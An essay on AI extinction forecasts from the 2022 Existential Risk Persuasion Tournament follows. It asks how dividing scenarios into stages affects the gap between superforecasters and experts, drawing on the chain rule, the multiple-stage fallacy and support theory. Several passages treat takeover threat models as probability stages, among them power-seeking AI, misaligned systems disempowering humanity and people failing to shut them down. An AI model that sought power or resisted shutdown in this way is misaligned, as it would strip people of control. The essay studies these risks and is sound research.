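# How splitting AI extinction scenarios into stages affects disagreement between forecasters

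## The 2022 tournament and the question of stages

Some researchers think artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, either because people lose control of systems more capable than themselves or because someone uses such systems to kill on an enormous scale. Forecasters have no past cases to base a probability on, so they rely on judgment, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

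Some forecasters estimate the probability of AI extinction directly, while others use *decomposition*, dividing the path to extinction into steps or routes, putting a probability on each and combining the results. Two people who divide the path differently might reach very different estimates even if they share most of their beliefs about AI, and then some of their disagreement would come from the method. How much is an open question. A good test case is a disagreement from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022.

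### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions in forecasting tournaments. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related threats. In separate posts co-written with FRI, Rose Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table lists AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

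The tournament had four rounds. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, as Matt Clancy describes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), each superforecaster group merged with an expert group for a second debate, and afterwards everyone submitted individual forecasts again. The teams also wrote wikis that gave the best argument for the team's median forecast and the case for higher and lower numbers.

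It is hard to reward accurate forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the money if it happened. According to the essay *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money instead rewarded arguments that persuaded other participants, correct forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and correct guesses about what other people would guess.

The XPT used *reciprocal scoring* for every question with a date later than 2030. Each forecaster gave a personal probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. The closer those predictions were to the actual answers, the higher the forecaster scored. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range scenarios and other topics that are hard to score objectively. It does not directly test the forecaster's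 own probability, and it is not yet known whether people who are good at predicting others' answers are also accurate about the year 2100.

Hadshar found that people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. In the top-scoring fifth of each group, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, a much narrower gap than in the full groups. This is weak evidence that the best judges nearly agree, because the expert figure comes from five people and the superforecasters owed their better scores to predicting one another. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well, but superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

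### What the two groups answered

Forecasters in the XPT answered questions about two outcomes. *Extinction* meant that AI kills everyone or reduces the human population below 5,000. *Catastrophe* meant that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians below come from Hadshar, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Outcome and date | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
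|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.62 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 4.27 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.87 |

Most of the XPT's experts specialised in fields other than AI. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, and 30 answered the catastrophe question. The 3% figure is the median of those 29 extinction forecasts, and recruiting a few different experts could have changed it.

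The recruits weren't a random sample either. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the July 2023 post that introduced the results, pointed out that about 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The expert median describes a particular set of volunteers and shouldn't be read as the opinion of the AI profession.

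*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. According to the institute's announcement, few of even the most active participants changed their minds, though participants could earn money by persuading others.

Karger and colleagues say this result would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians, who revise a probability exactly as far as new evidence warrants. They find it less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think when a wrong answer is less likely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

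Some participants gave more mundane explanations for the stalemate in comments on the announcement. One recalled being on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive and the details had been forgotten by then. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated arguments and had wanted to set up calls. If they are right, the stalemate is weak evidence about how a better debate would turn out.

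Events so far haven't settled the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They had given a 2.3% chance to the gold-level result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while the experts had given it 8.6%. Over all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-run risk.

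### Chains and routes

None of these explanations involves how people pictured the path to extinction. The XPT wouldn't show this directly, because its main AI-risk questions asked for a *holistic forecast*, a probability for the final outcome without stages. Participants may have worked through several steps in private, but we can't tell from that number alone. A survey after the tournament did ask some conditional questions.

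Suppose a homeowner wants to know the chance that her basement will flood this winter. She thinks a flood would take a severe storm, which she puts at 50%, then a blocked drain during the storm (20%), then a pump that fails while the drain is blocked (30%). Each of these steps is a *stage*, and its probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The structure is *conjunctive* because a flood requires every stage, so she multiplies the probabilities and gets 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%.

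Her husband accepts the 3% for storms but also considers a burst pipe (2%) and a leaking boiler (1%). Any one of the three would flood the basement, so his structure is *disjunctive*. If the routes are independent, the chance of none happening is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, about 94.1%, which leaves 5.9% for a flood. His total is almost twice hers, although they agree about storms, the only route both have considered.

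A forecaster can split an AI extinction scenario into stages that must all happen, or into alternative ways it could happen. The stages might be that someone develops very advanced AI, the AI acquires harmful aims, people give it power or fail to stop it taking power, and it then kills nearly everyone. The alternatives might include engineered disease, nuclear war or an attack on supply chains. The XPT teams' written rationales contain material for both approaches.

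### The hypothesis

The idea that stages explain some of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts has two parts. The first is that the two groups divide the scenario into stages differently. In the simplest version, superforecasters multiply probabilities along a chain of stages while experts add up the probabilities of separate routes to extinction, though subtler differences would also count. The second is that their totals would be closer if they used the same stages. When people who disagree give probabilities for the same set of stages, they are working in a *matched structure*, and the prediction is that the gap there is smaller than the gap between their holistic forecasts.

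The first part could be true even if the second is false. For example, once her husband mentions the pipe and the boiler, the homeowner might judge both risks negligible and stay near 3%. The totals could also converge for reasons that have little to do with splitting the question into stages. Working through any set of sub-questions takes time and makes people think harder, which might change their answers. A long chain of stages might also lower everyone's total, an alleged error known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

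A clean test would randomly assign different structures to members of both groups and compare the gap under each. No published study appears to have done this. The existing evidence is indirect, and some of it suggests other explanations. The institute's announcement reports that predictions were highly correlated across topics, with people who gave higher risks for AI also tending to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons. A difference only in how people divide AI scenarios into stages can't explain that. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, suggests in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people may simply differ about how fragile the world is. The correlation doesn't rule out the hypothesis, however, since the same pattern would appear if some people habitually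 divided every hazard into many stages.

### Disagreements that look alike

Disagreement that comes from splitting a scenario into different stages is easy to confuse with two other kinds. Suppose a neighbour accepts the homeowner's chain of storm, drain and pump, but has seen the pump and puts its chance of failing at 90%. His total is 9%, while hers is 3%. They already use the same stages, so agreeing on stages won't help, and they need to look at the pump. Now suppose a lodger says 20% because he counts any damp patch on the floor as a flood. He may agree with the homeowner about the storm, the drain and the pump but be answering a different question.

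The XPT did a lot to keep participants from disagreeing merely because they defined terms differently. Karger says in the interview that the organisers spent about six months on definitions and gave participants some three pages on what an AI-caused existential catastrophe meant. Both groups had the same text, though they could still have interpreted it differently.

Comparisons between studies lack this protection. Hadshar compares the XPT's numbers with the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, but warns that Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction, and that his period runs to 2120. Even people close to the data can confuse its figures. In the interview, Karger recalls the AI extinction forecasts as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the tournament's medians for extinction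 from all causes.

It is harder to tell whether forecasters divide the scenario into different stages or assign different probabilities to the same stage, and the headline medians allow only a rough attempt. If catastrophe is the first stage and extinction given catastrophe is the second, the experts' medians for 2100 imply that about 25% of catastrophes end in extinction (3 divided by 12), and the superforecasters' medians imply about 18% (0.38 divided by 2.13). The groups differ by a factor of 5.6 at the first stage and only 1.4 at the second, which multiply to the 7.9 in the table. On this reading, most of the disagreement is about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity at all.

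That is suggestive, but I wouldn't lean on it heavily.

Dividing one group median by another gives a different result from asking each person for the conditional probability. Also, an extinction that unfolded slowly might never meet the five-year test for catastrophe. Nor can the calculation show why the groups differ at the first stage. They might assign different probabilities to the same sub-stages or have different sub-stages in mind.

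### Two measures of the gap

Whether experts and superforecasters disagree more or less over longer periods depends on how the gap between them is measured. The *gap ratio*, which is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters', falls from 200 for extinction by 2030 to about 8 for extinction by 2100. Between the same two forecasts, the difference between the medians grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points.

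The choice between percentage points and ratios also affects whether AI looks special. In its announcement, the institute said that, in percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. According to a comment below the announcement, the median forecast for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55% among experts and 0.074% among superforecasters. Those medians are only about half a percentage point apart, but their ratio is 7.4, nearly the same as for AI.

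When forecasts are split into stages, the ratio has a clear advantage over the difference in percentage points, because adding a stage to which both groups give the same probability doesn't change it. Suppose the two groups had assumed that very advanced AI arrives when they gave their forecasts of 3% and 0.38%, and both then put the chance of its arrival at 50%. Their totals would drop to 1.5% and 0.19%. The difference would halve, from 2.6 to 1.3 percentage points, although neither group had changed its mind about the disputed stages. The ratio would stay at 7.9. Readers of a study that reported only percentage points could mistake the effect of the shared stage for agreement.

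Ratios become unreliable close to zero, however. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 is one in a million, and Karger says in the interview that researchers don't know how to elicit probabilities this low. If that median had been one in 100,000, the ratio would have fallen from 200 to 20, while the difference would have stayed at about 0.02 percentage points. The difference also matters more to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected deaths depend on the absolute probability. Later sections therefore give both measures where the data allow.

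## What probability theory says structure can and cannot do

### The chain rule

Dividing a forecast into stages can't change it if the forecaster's probabilities obey the rules of probability. The rule that matters here is the *chain rule*, which for four events is:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

It holds for any events, in any order, whether or not they influence one another. The homeowner in the earlier example began with the storm, and her figures for a storm and a blocked drain together came to 10%. She could instead have started with the drain, giving a 25% chance that it will block at some point this winter and a 40% chance that a severe storm will come while it is blocked. That also comes to 10%, and multiplying by her figure for the pump gives 3% again. If the second chain had come to 6%, she would know she had made a mistake,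 because both chains describe the same flood.

Routes follow a similar rule. The probability of a flood is the probability of a flood with a storm plus the probability of a flood without one. A decomposition is complete if it covers every way the outcome can happen and counts none of them twice. A forecaster's probabilities are *coherent* if they obey these rules. If they are, she gets the same total from every complete decomposition, and that total equals her holistic forecast.

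Two people with coherent probabilities who disagree about AI extinction would therefore disagree by exactly the same amount after agreeing on a set of stages, unless one of them learned something new from the exercise. If structure explains part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts, some of them must be breaking the rules of probability or leaving something out.

### How stages distort a total

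A forecaster can get the wrong total by judging a later stage without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose someone thinks extinction requires six things to go badly, and gives an even chance that AI is hard to control. Each of the six has a 95% chance of going badly if AI is hard to control, and a 25% chance if it is easy. Considered alone, each stage therefore has a probability of 60%, and multiplying the six together gives 4.7%. But once the first thing has gone badly, AI is probably hard to control, so the second is 80% likely to go badly too. The probabilities for the remaining four stages, each assuming that all the earlier ones went badly, are 90%, 94%, 95% and 95%. The correct total is 37%, about eight times as high as 4.7%.

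Leaving out routes also makes the total too low, but listing many routes can make it too high. Someone who lists twenty independent ways for AI to kill everyone and gives each a probability of 2% gets a total of 33%. If the right probability for each was 0.2%, the total should have been 4%, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 2% and 0.2%.

People may also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between an AI pessimist and an optimist, shows how this affects a long chain by splitting a claim that deserves a probability of 90% into 24 parts that must all be true. A respondent who gives every part 95% ends up at 29%. To get back to 90%, she would have to give each part about 99.6%, which looks absurdly confident.

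Finally, the outcome being forecast can change between the first stage and the last. A chain might begin as a forecast of human extinction and end with a stage in which AI permanently takes power from people. Multiplying the stage probabilities then gives the probability of losing power, which some people could survive, so comparing the result with an extinction forecast may suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist.

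Avoiding extreme probabilities distorts a forecast most when it combines with the choice of which outcome to split into stages. Suppose extinction needs six stages and a forecaster gives each 80%. The probability of extinction is then 0.8^6, or 26%. Now suppose she instead splits survival into six stages, such as having enough time to prepare and the technical problem being solvable, and gives each of those 80%. The probability of survival is then 26%, so the probability of extinction is 74%.

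She can't hold both views. If extinction has a probability of 26%, survival has 74%, so the six survival stages must average about 95%. But 80% may feel like a sensible, slightly worried answer to all twelve questions, in which case her probability of extinction depends on which six she answered. Small changes to each stage also compound. If she lowers each extinction stage from 80% to 60%, the total drops from 26% to under 5%.

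None of this produces a gap between two groups unless it affects them differently. If experts and superforecasters both cut every stage by a quarter, their totals fall by the same proportion and the ratio between them doesn't change. Hedging towards 50% can change the ratio. Suppose a worried forecaster believes 90% at each of six stages and a skeptic believes 50%. Their totals are 53% and 1.6%, a ratio of 34. If the worried forecaster hedges and writes 70%, her total drops to 12% and the ratio to 7.5. So if both answered the same six questions in an experiment, the measured gap could be much smaller even though neither had changed their mind.

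### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, thinks such mistakes are common enough to name. His Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* defines the fallacy as listing stages on the way to an outcome, putting a probability on each, and multiplying them to reach a small number. He argues that this method can make almost any claim look unlikely, including claims that turn out to be true.

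His main example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, from an early free-for-all through the first primaries to a final contest at the convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets gave him a 75% chance.

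Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast in August might have been reasonable, since Trump's rise surprised many people. He objects to the 25%. If Trump had already survived four rounds, he was probably a strong candidate, and Silver hadn't taken that into account in his estimates for the later stages. Yudkowsky thinks this adjustment is hard even for people who know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than seeing it happen.

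The comparison is a little unfair to Silver. Traders in March knew how decisively Trump had won the early contests, whereas anyone forecasting in August had to average over narrow and crushing wins. Still, a threefold difference is a lot to explain in that way. Silver later decided that his estimate had been too low. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion of his self-criticism, quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% was too little but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Six stages with a probability of 70% each give 12%, so fairly modest corrections would have been enough.

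Yudkowsky also blames the neglect of alternative routes and people's preference for middling probabilities. He adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages. He thinks people who have studied overconfidence are especially vulnerable. To match the market's 75% in March, a forecaster might have needed 80% for Trump winning enough delegates and 90% for the convention after that. Someone who has read that events given a 90% probability often happen less than 90% of the time would hesitate to give those numbers. He advises giving up the method altogether, calling it "a doomed methodology".

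That advice goes further than his argument supports, because the errors he lists come from bad inputs and the multiplication itself is correct. A commenter on the dialogue about generalization jokingly calls the belief that the chain rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". The commenter also complains that people in these debates often use the fallacy's name without looking for the actual mistake, such as treating an optional stage as necessary.

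### Which outcome gets the chain

The argument moved to AI when Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used a chain to estimate the risk of catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out six premises about AI systems that seek power over people, and put the probability that all six would hold by 2070 at about 5%. An appendix condensed the six premises into three stages.

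In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares says the 5% estimate is far too low and suspects the method. He argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain at every stage will drift towards 50%, so a chain of *n* stages will come to about 1 in 2ⁿ, or 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. He points out that 5% falls between the two, and worries that it depends more on the number of stages than on anything about AI.

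This is only a suspicion. Plenty of estimates fall between 1.6% and 12.5%, and someone who had thought carefully about each stage could easily arrive at one of them. Asking Carlsmith to defend the individual probabilities would test the suspicion.

Carlsmith also presented the argument in reverse, with premises about things going well. Soares replies that this doesn't help, because the reversed argument is disjunctive. If catastrophe requires every stage to go badly, one stage going well is enough for survival, so someone who gives each of six stages a 50% chance of going well will conclude that humanity has a 63 in 64 chance of surviving. Both versions are the same calculation, so their agreement is not evidence that the result is right.

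Soares thinks a better check is to split survival into conditions that must all hold. In his example, people might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. A forecaster trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says these aren't his own numbers. He uses them to show that the same cautious habits can produce a small probability of survival as easily as a small probability of catastrophe, and he thinks a forecaster should have to reconcile the two.

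Carlsmith answers that survival doesn't strictly need all three, since people might get through with less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Here an argument for pessimism makes the familiar error of omitting a route. In the dialogue about generalization, an optimist also makes the charge against a pessimist, who argues that two dozen things will change when AI becomes stronger than people and that safety measures must cope with all of them on the first attempt. The optimist replies that one could have used the same method to prove image generators impossible, since they have to get hands, birds and pleasing colours right, but these aren't independent problems and the generators exist.

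The choice of outcome can also influence which risks people consider. A chain about catastrophe can lead people to picture one AI system and ask whether it would take over. But lasting safety requires every developer with access to the technology to avoid releasing such a system, or someone to stop those who try. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 40%. A chain about reaching safety makes people think about the number of developers. It can also become too broad, because "humanity reaches a safe and flourishing future" requires preventing misuse and solving many other problems unrelated to whether AI systems seize power.

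Soares ran one small test on himself. He gave quick probabilities for Carlsmith's three-stage version and got 77%. He predicted that the six-stage version would come out lower, and got 69%. This is weak evidence, because he had just predicted the result and was rounding to the nearest five points. Still, doubling the number of stages changed his total by a factor of 1.1, while he and Carlsmith disagreed by a factor of about 17.

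### The case for staged estimates

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that every argument has some true degree of conjunctiveness, and that the skill lies in choosing stages that match it. He doesn't accept that long chains are suspect in general. His example is the claim that on New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone estimating the probability of that should multiply. Many confident predictions about technology also require several things to all happen, though less obviously, and a rule against multiplying would shield them from deserved criticism.

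To handle hidden correlations, he says forecasters should add a stage for any underlying fact that makes several other stages more likely. Silver could have put a probability on Trump being an unusually effective campaigner, then estimated Trump's chances of winning under each answer. In the example with six 60% stages, the forecaster would first ask whether AI is hard to control. The probability of passing through all six stages is 73.5% if it is and 0.02% if it isn't. Averaging the two gives 37%, and the forecaster doesn't have to imagine a series of surprises.

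Carlsmith isn't sure how much correlation there is in the AI case. He agrees that trillion-dollar damage and the full loss of human control are probably more correlated than his numbers allowed, and says he has been thinking about revising them. But he can't see why the difficulty of making AI safe should have much to do with when advanced AI arrives. He finds connections through forecasters' track records most plausible. If Yudkowsky's predictions about the early stages came true, that would be a reason to trust him about the later ones.

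He concedes less about omitted routes. He thinks nearly every serious AI takeover scenario satisfies his premises, and doubts that the exceptions account for more than half the probability. Even if they accounted for exactly half, his 5% would become 10%, still far below 77%. He also thinks three stages is close to the minimum, since advanced AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

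Stages are most useful for showing people where they disagree. Carlsmith could tell Soares that he was more optimistic about many things, including the difficulty of the technical problem, the speed of progress and people's ability to correct mistakes. He therefore had real doubts about several premises to which Soares gave more than 90%, and together these doubts made his overall forecast much lower. They could not have learned this from two holistic forecasts of 5% and 77%. Carlsmith could also name the beliefs behind his number, which weakens the suspicion that it was an accident of the format.

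Anyone who suspects that stages are lowering a forecaster's estimate can also ask her for a holistic forecast, preferably first so that the calculation doesn't influence it. If her holistic forecast is 20% and her three stages multiply to 5%, at least one of them is wrong. She can then consider whether she would multiply each stage's probability by about 1.6, which would close the gap. The check doesn't show which forecast to trust, because the same person made both and nobody has a record of accuracy on extinction with either method.

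The software engineer Jeff Kaufman draws on practical experience to defend the use of stages. Yudkowsky had singled out his estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he did condition each step on the earlier ones, and that he saw no alternative route likely enough to matter. Nor was he motivated to be skeptical, since he had hoped the estimate would be high enough for him to sign up. He admits that it is hard to imagine earlier surprises vividly enough, and that the many "other" categories in his first version added up to a 75% chance of failure.

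Kaufman adds that businesses routinely predict what share of people will end up buying something by estimating how many will pass each step and multiplying. He says this does much better than guessing the final share. The example shows that multiplication can work, but under unusually favourable conditions. A company can count how many people who reached the payment page went on to pay, so its figures are already conditional on passing the earlier steps. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable data on how many civilisations that built misaligned AI went on to lose control of it.

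### Five stages after a 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares renewed this argument in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a review, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers didn't intend. He gave a 90% chance that people would build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training would fail to align them, 30% that better methods would then fail too, 40% that people would then fail to shut the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that the systems would be capable of defeating humanity.

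He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. As quoted in a long rebuttal by Max Harms, an AI safety researcher at MIRI, he said he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier failures. He argued that Trump's early victories made the later ones very likely, whereas learning that AI was misaligned by default wouldn't make it nearly certain that everyone dies. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake, believing a long argument because each step sounds plausible. Five steps at 90% each give only a 59% chance that all of them hold.

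Harms replies that calling a probability conditional doesn't guarantee that it is. He objects especially to the reviewer's appeal to an "outside view" of each step, a general sense that controversial claims deserve doubt. To show the problem, he imagines a forecaster who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. A reasonable-sounding 99% chance of survival each year implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century. The forecaster takes the same attitude to each stage as the reviewer, but ends up pessimistic where the reviewer ended up optimistic.

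The crucial figure in the reviewer's chain is probably the second 30%. If ordinary training has failed, AI is probably hard to align, so the better methods should look less promising than they did at the start. Raising the probability of that stage to 60% would double his total to 5.2%. Whether he should raise it depends on why training would fail, which he can't determine by applying the chain rule or naming a fallacy.

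Harms says the chain also leaves out routes, such as a single rogue system among many safe ones or a gradual loss of human influence. Deliberate misuse is missing too, though the reviewer had given it a separate 8%. The review is also inconsistent about the outcome. It describes the 2.6% as a credence in extinction, but the chain's last stage includes cases where AI only disempowers people.

Harms and the reviewer even had trouble interpreting one stage the same way. The reviewer had agreed that Harms's paraphrase of the chain was accurate. One stage mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI on people's ratings of its answers, and Harms argued at length that it wouldn't be enough. Another reader then suggested that the reviewer had probably meant present-day alignment methods in general. Harms conceded that, if so, much of his section might fail. Giving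 forecasters the same wording doesn't ensure that they are judging the same stages, and researchers who survey hundreds of people can't discuss with each of them what a question means.

### Dividing a gap among stages

When two people have used the same chain, arithmetic can show how much each stage contributes to the gap between them. The ratio of their totals equals the product of the ratios at each stage. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

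log(total ratio) = log(ratio at stage 1) + log(ratio at stage 2) + … + log(ratio at stage *n*)

Each stage's share of the gap is the logarithm of that stage's ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio. For a real example, Soares put his own probabilities beside Carlsmith's for the three-stage version, which concerns APS systems. APS is Carlsmith's term for AI with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

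| Stage, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 | 9.5% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% | 2.7 | 35.3% |
| Misaligned systems, once deployed, disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 4.8 | 55.2% |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 16.9 | 100% |

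The forecasters nearly agree about whether the technology will arrive. More than half of their disagreement is about what happens after people deploy misaligned systems, which would have been hard to guess from their overall probabilities.

A disagreement measured in percentage points can't be divided uniquely among the stages, because the effect of changing one stage depends on the probabilities at the others. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figure for the last stage and kept the rest, his total would rise by 17 points. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's figure, his total would fall by 61 points. In both cases, the total changes by a factor of 4.75.

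Each stage's share of the disagreement still depends on how people define and order the stages. Soares warned that he was using his own broader concept of dangerous AI instead of Carlsmith's APS systems, and that some of his apparent disagreement about the last stage might belong to the one before it. Merging two stages only adds their shares together, but changing the order can change the shares completely.

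Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both think disaster requires an AI with harmful aims and people losing control of it. The optimist gives harmful aims a 20% chance, and loss of control a 50% chance if the aims are harmful, for a total of 10%. The pessimist gives 80% and 50%, for a total of 40%. The fourfold gap seems to be entirely about aims. If they are asked about control first, the optimist might give a 12.5% chance of losing control of AI, and an 80% chance that it has harmful aims if that happens, which also makes 10%. The pessimist might give 50% and 80%, which again makes 40%. The gap then seems to be entirely about control.

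Each person's answers to the two versions are consistent, so neither version is wrong. The pessimist thinks people have an even chance of losing control whatever the AI's aims are, while the optimist thinks they would rarely lose control of an AI with good aims. That difference doesn't appear in the first chain, because it concerns a world in which the disaster doesn't happen. A finding that most of a disagreement "comes from" one stage therefore depends on which stages are listed and in what order. It can help people decide what to discuss next, but it doesn't establish the cause of the disagreement.

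The ratio between two forecasts depends on whether they give the probability of catastrophe or of avoiding it. Soares's probability of catastrophe is 17 times Carlsmith's, but Carlsmith's probability of avoiding it is only about four times Soares's. Studies that report ratios should use the same outcome throughout.

### Why medians do not multiply

The logarithm method is exact for two individuals but may not be for groups, because researchers usually have group medians, and the product of a group's stage medians needn't equal the median of its members' totals.

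Suppose one forecaster gives two stages probabilities of 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and a third gives 50% to both. The median at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives 25%. But multiplying each forecaster's own probabilities gives 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. The product of the medians is nearly three times too high because the two forecasters who think one stage is likely think the other is unlikely.

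The product of the stage medians can also be lower than the median total. If the three forecasters give the two stages 90% and 40%, 40% and 90%, and 40% and 40%, the stage medians multiply to 16%, while the median total is 36%. The two methods agree if the same person has the median answer at every stage and the median total, which happens when the forecasters rank in the same order at every stage.

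This can create or hide a gap between groups. For example, the first three forecasters have the same median at each stage as a group whose members all say 50% at both stages. The logarithm method therefore shows no disagreement between the two groups, but the median total is 9% for the first and 25% for the second. The same problem affects the earlier split of the tournament gap into catastrophe and extinction stages. The catastrophe stage accounts for about 84% of that gap in logarithms, but this figure is calculated entirely from group medians.

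Researchers can avoid the difficulty if they have each person's answers and not only the published medians. They can multiply each person's stage probabilities together before taking the median. They can also use geometric means, because the geometric mean of everyone's totals equals the product of the geometric means at each stage, provided nobody answers zero.

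## Laboratory experiments on dividing up an event

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often break the rules of probability and overlook possibilities, so the way an event is divided can change the total probability they give it. Their experiments are about car faults, diagnoses and the weather, but unlike in comparisons of AI forecasters, the researchers chose at random who read which description of an event. If two groups then give clearly different probabilities for the same event, the description is almost certainly the cause.

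### Listing the causes of an event

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out the main theory of these effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

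P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

*Unpacking* an event means replacing a general description of it with a list of the specific ways it could happen. The list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and make the others more vivid, so it usually adds support for the event. Unpacking an event therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students put the chance that a randomly selected death was from natural causes at 58%. For separate questions about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average estimates were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

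The students may have taken the mention of a cause as a hint that it was common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit gave no hint about how common that number of children was, yet the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Doctors also judge a set of possibilities more likely when some of them are named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and "none of the above" got 50% on average. The other half saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Those three and "none of the above" got 69% in total, although together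 they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis got 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

These doctors may have forgotten about appendicitis until they saw it on the list. Forgetting can't explain the results of a second experiment, in which 52 expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later but within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which total 164% rather than 100%. The other outcomes were obvious, but the physicians gave more attention to the one named in their question.

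The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students about the same patient. Those asked whether he would survive his hospital stay said 78%, and those asked whether he would die said 21%, for a total of 99%. A question about whether AI will cause extinction also has two possible answers. If the medical result carries over, asking about extinction instead of survival shouldn't have inflated anyone's forecast in the tournament. Any inflation would have to come from lists that forecasters made for themselves or read in their teams' wikis.

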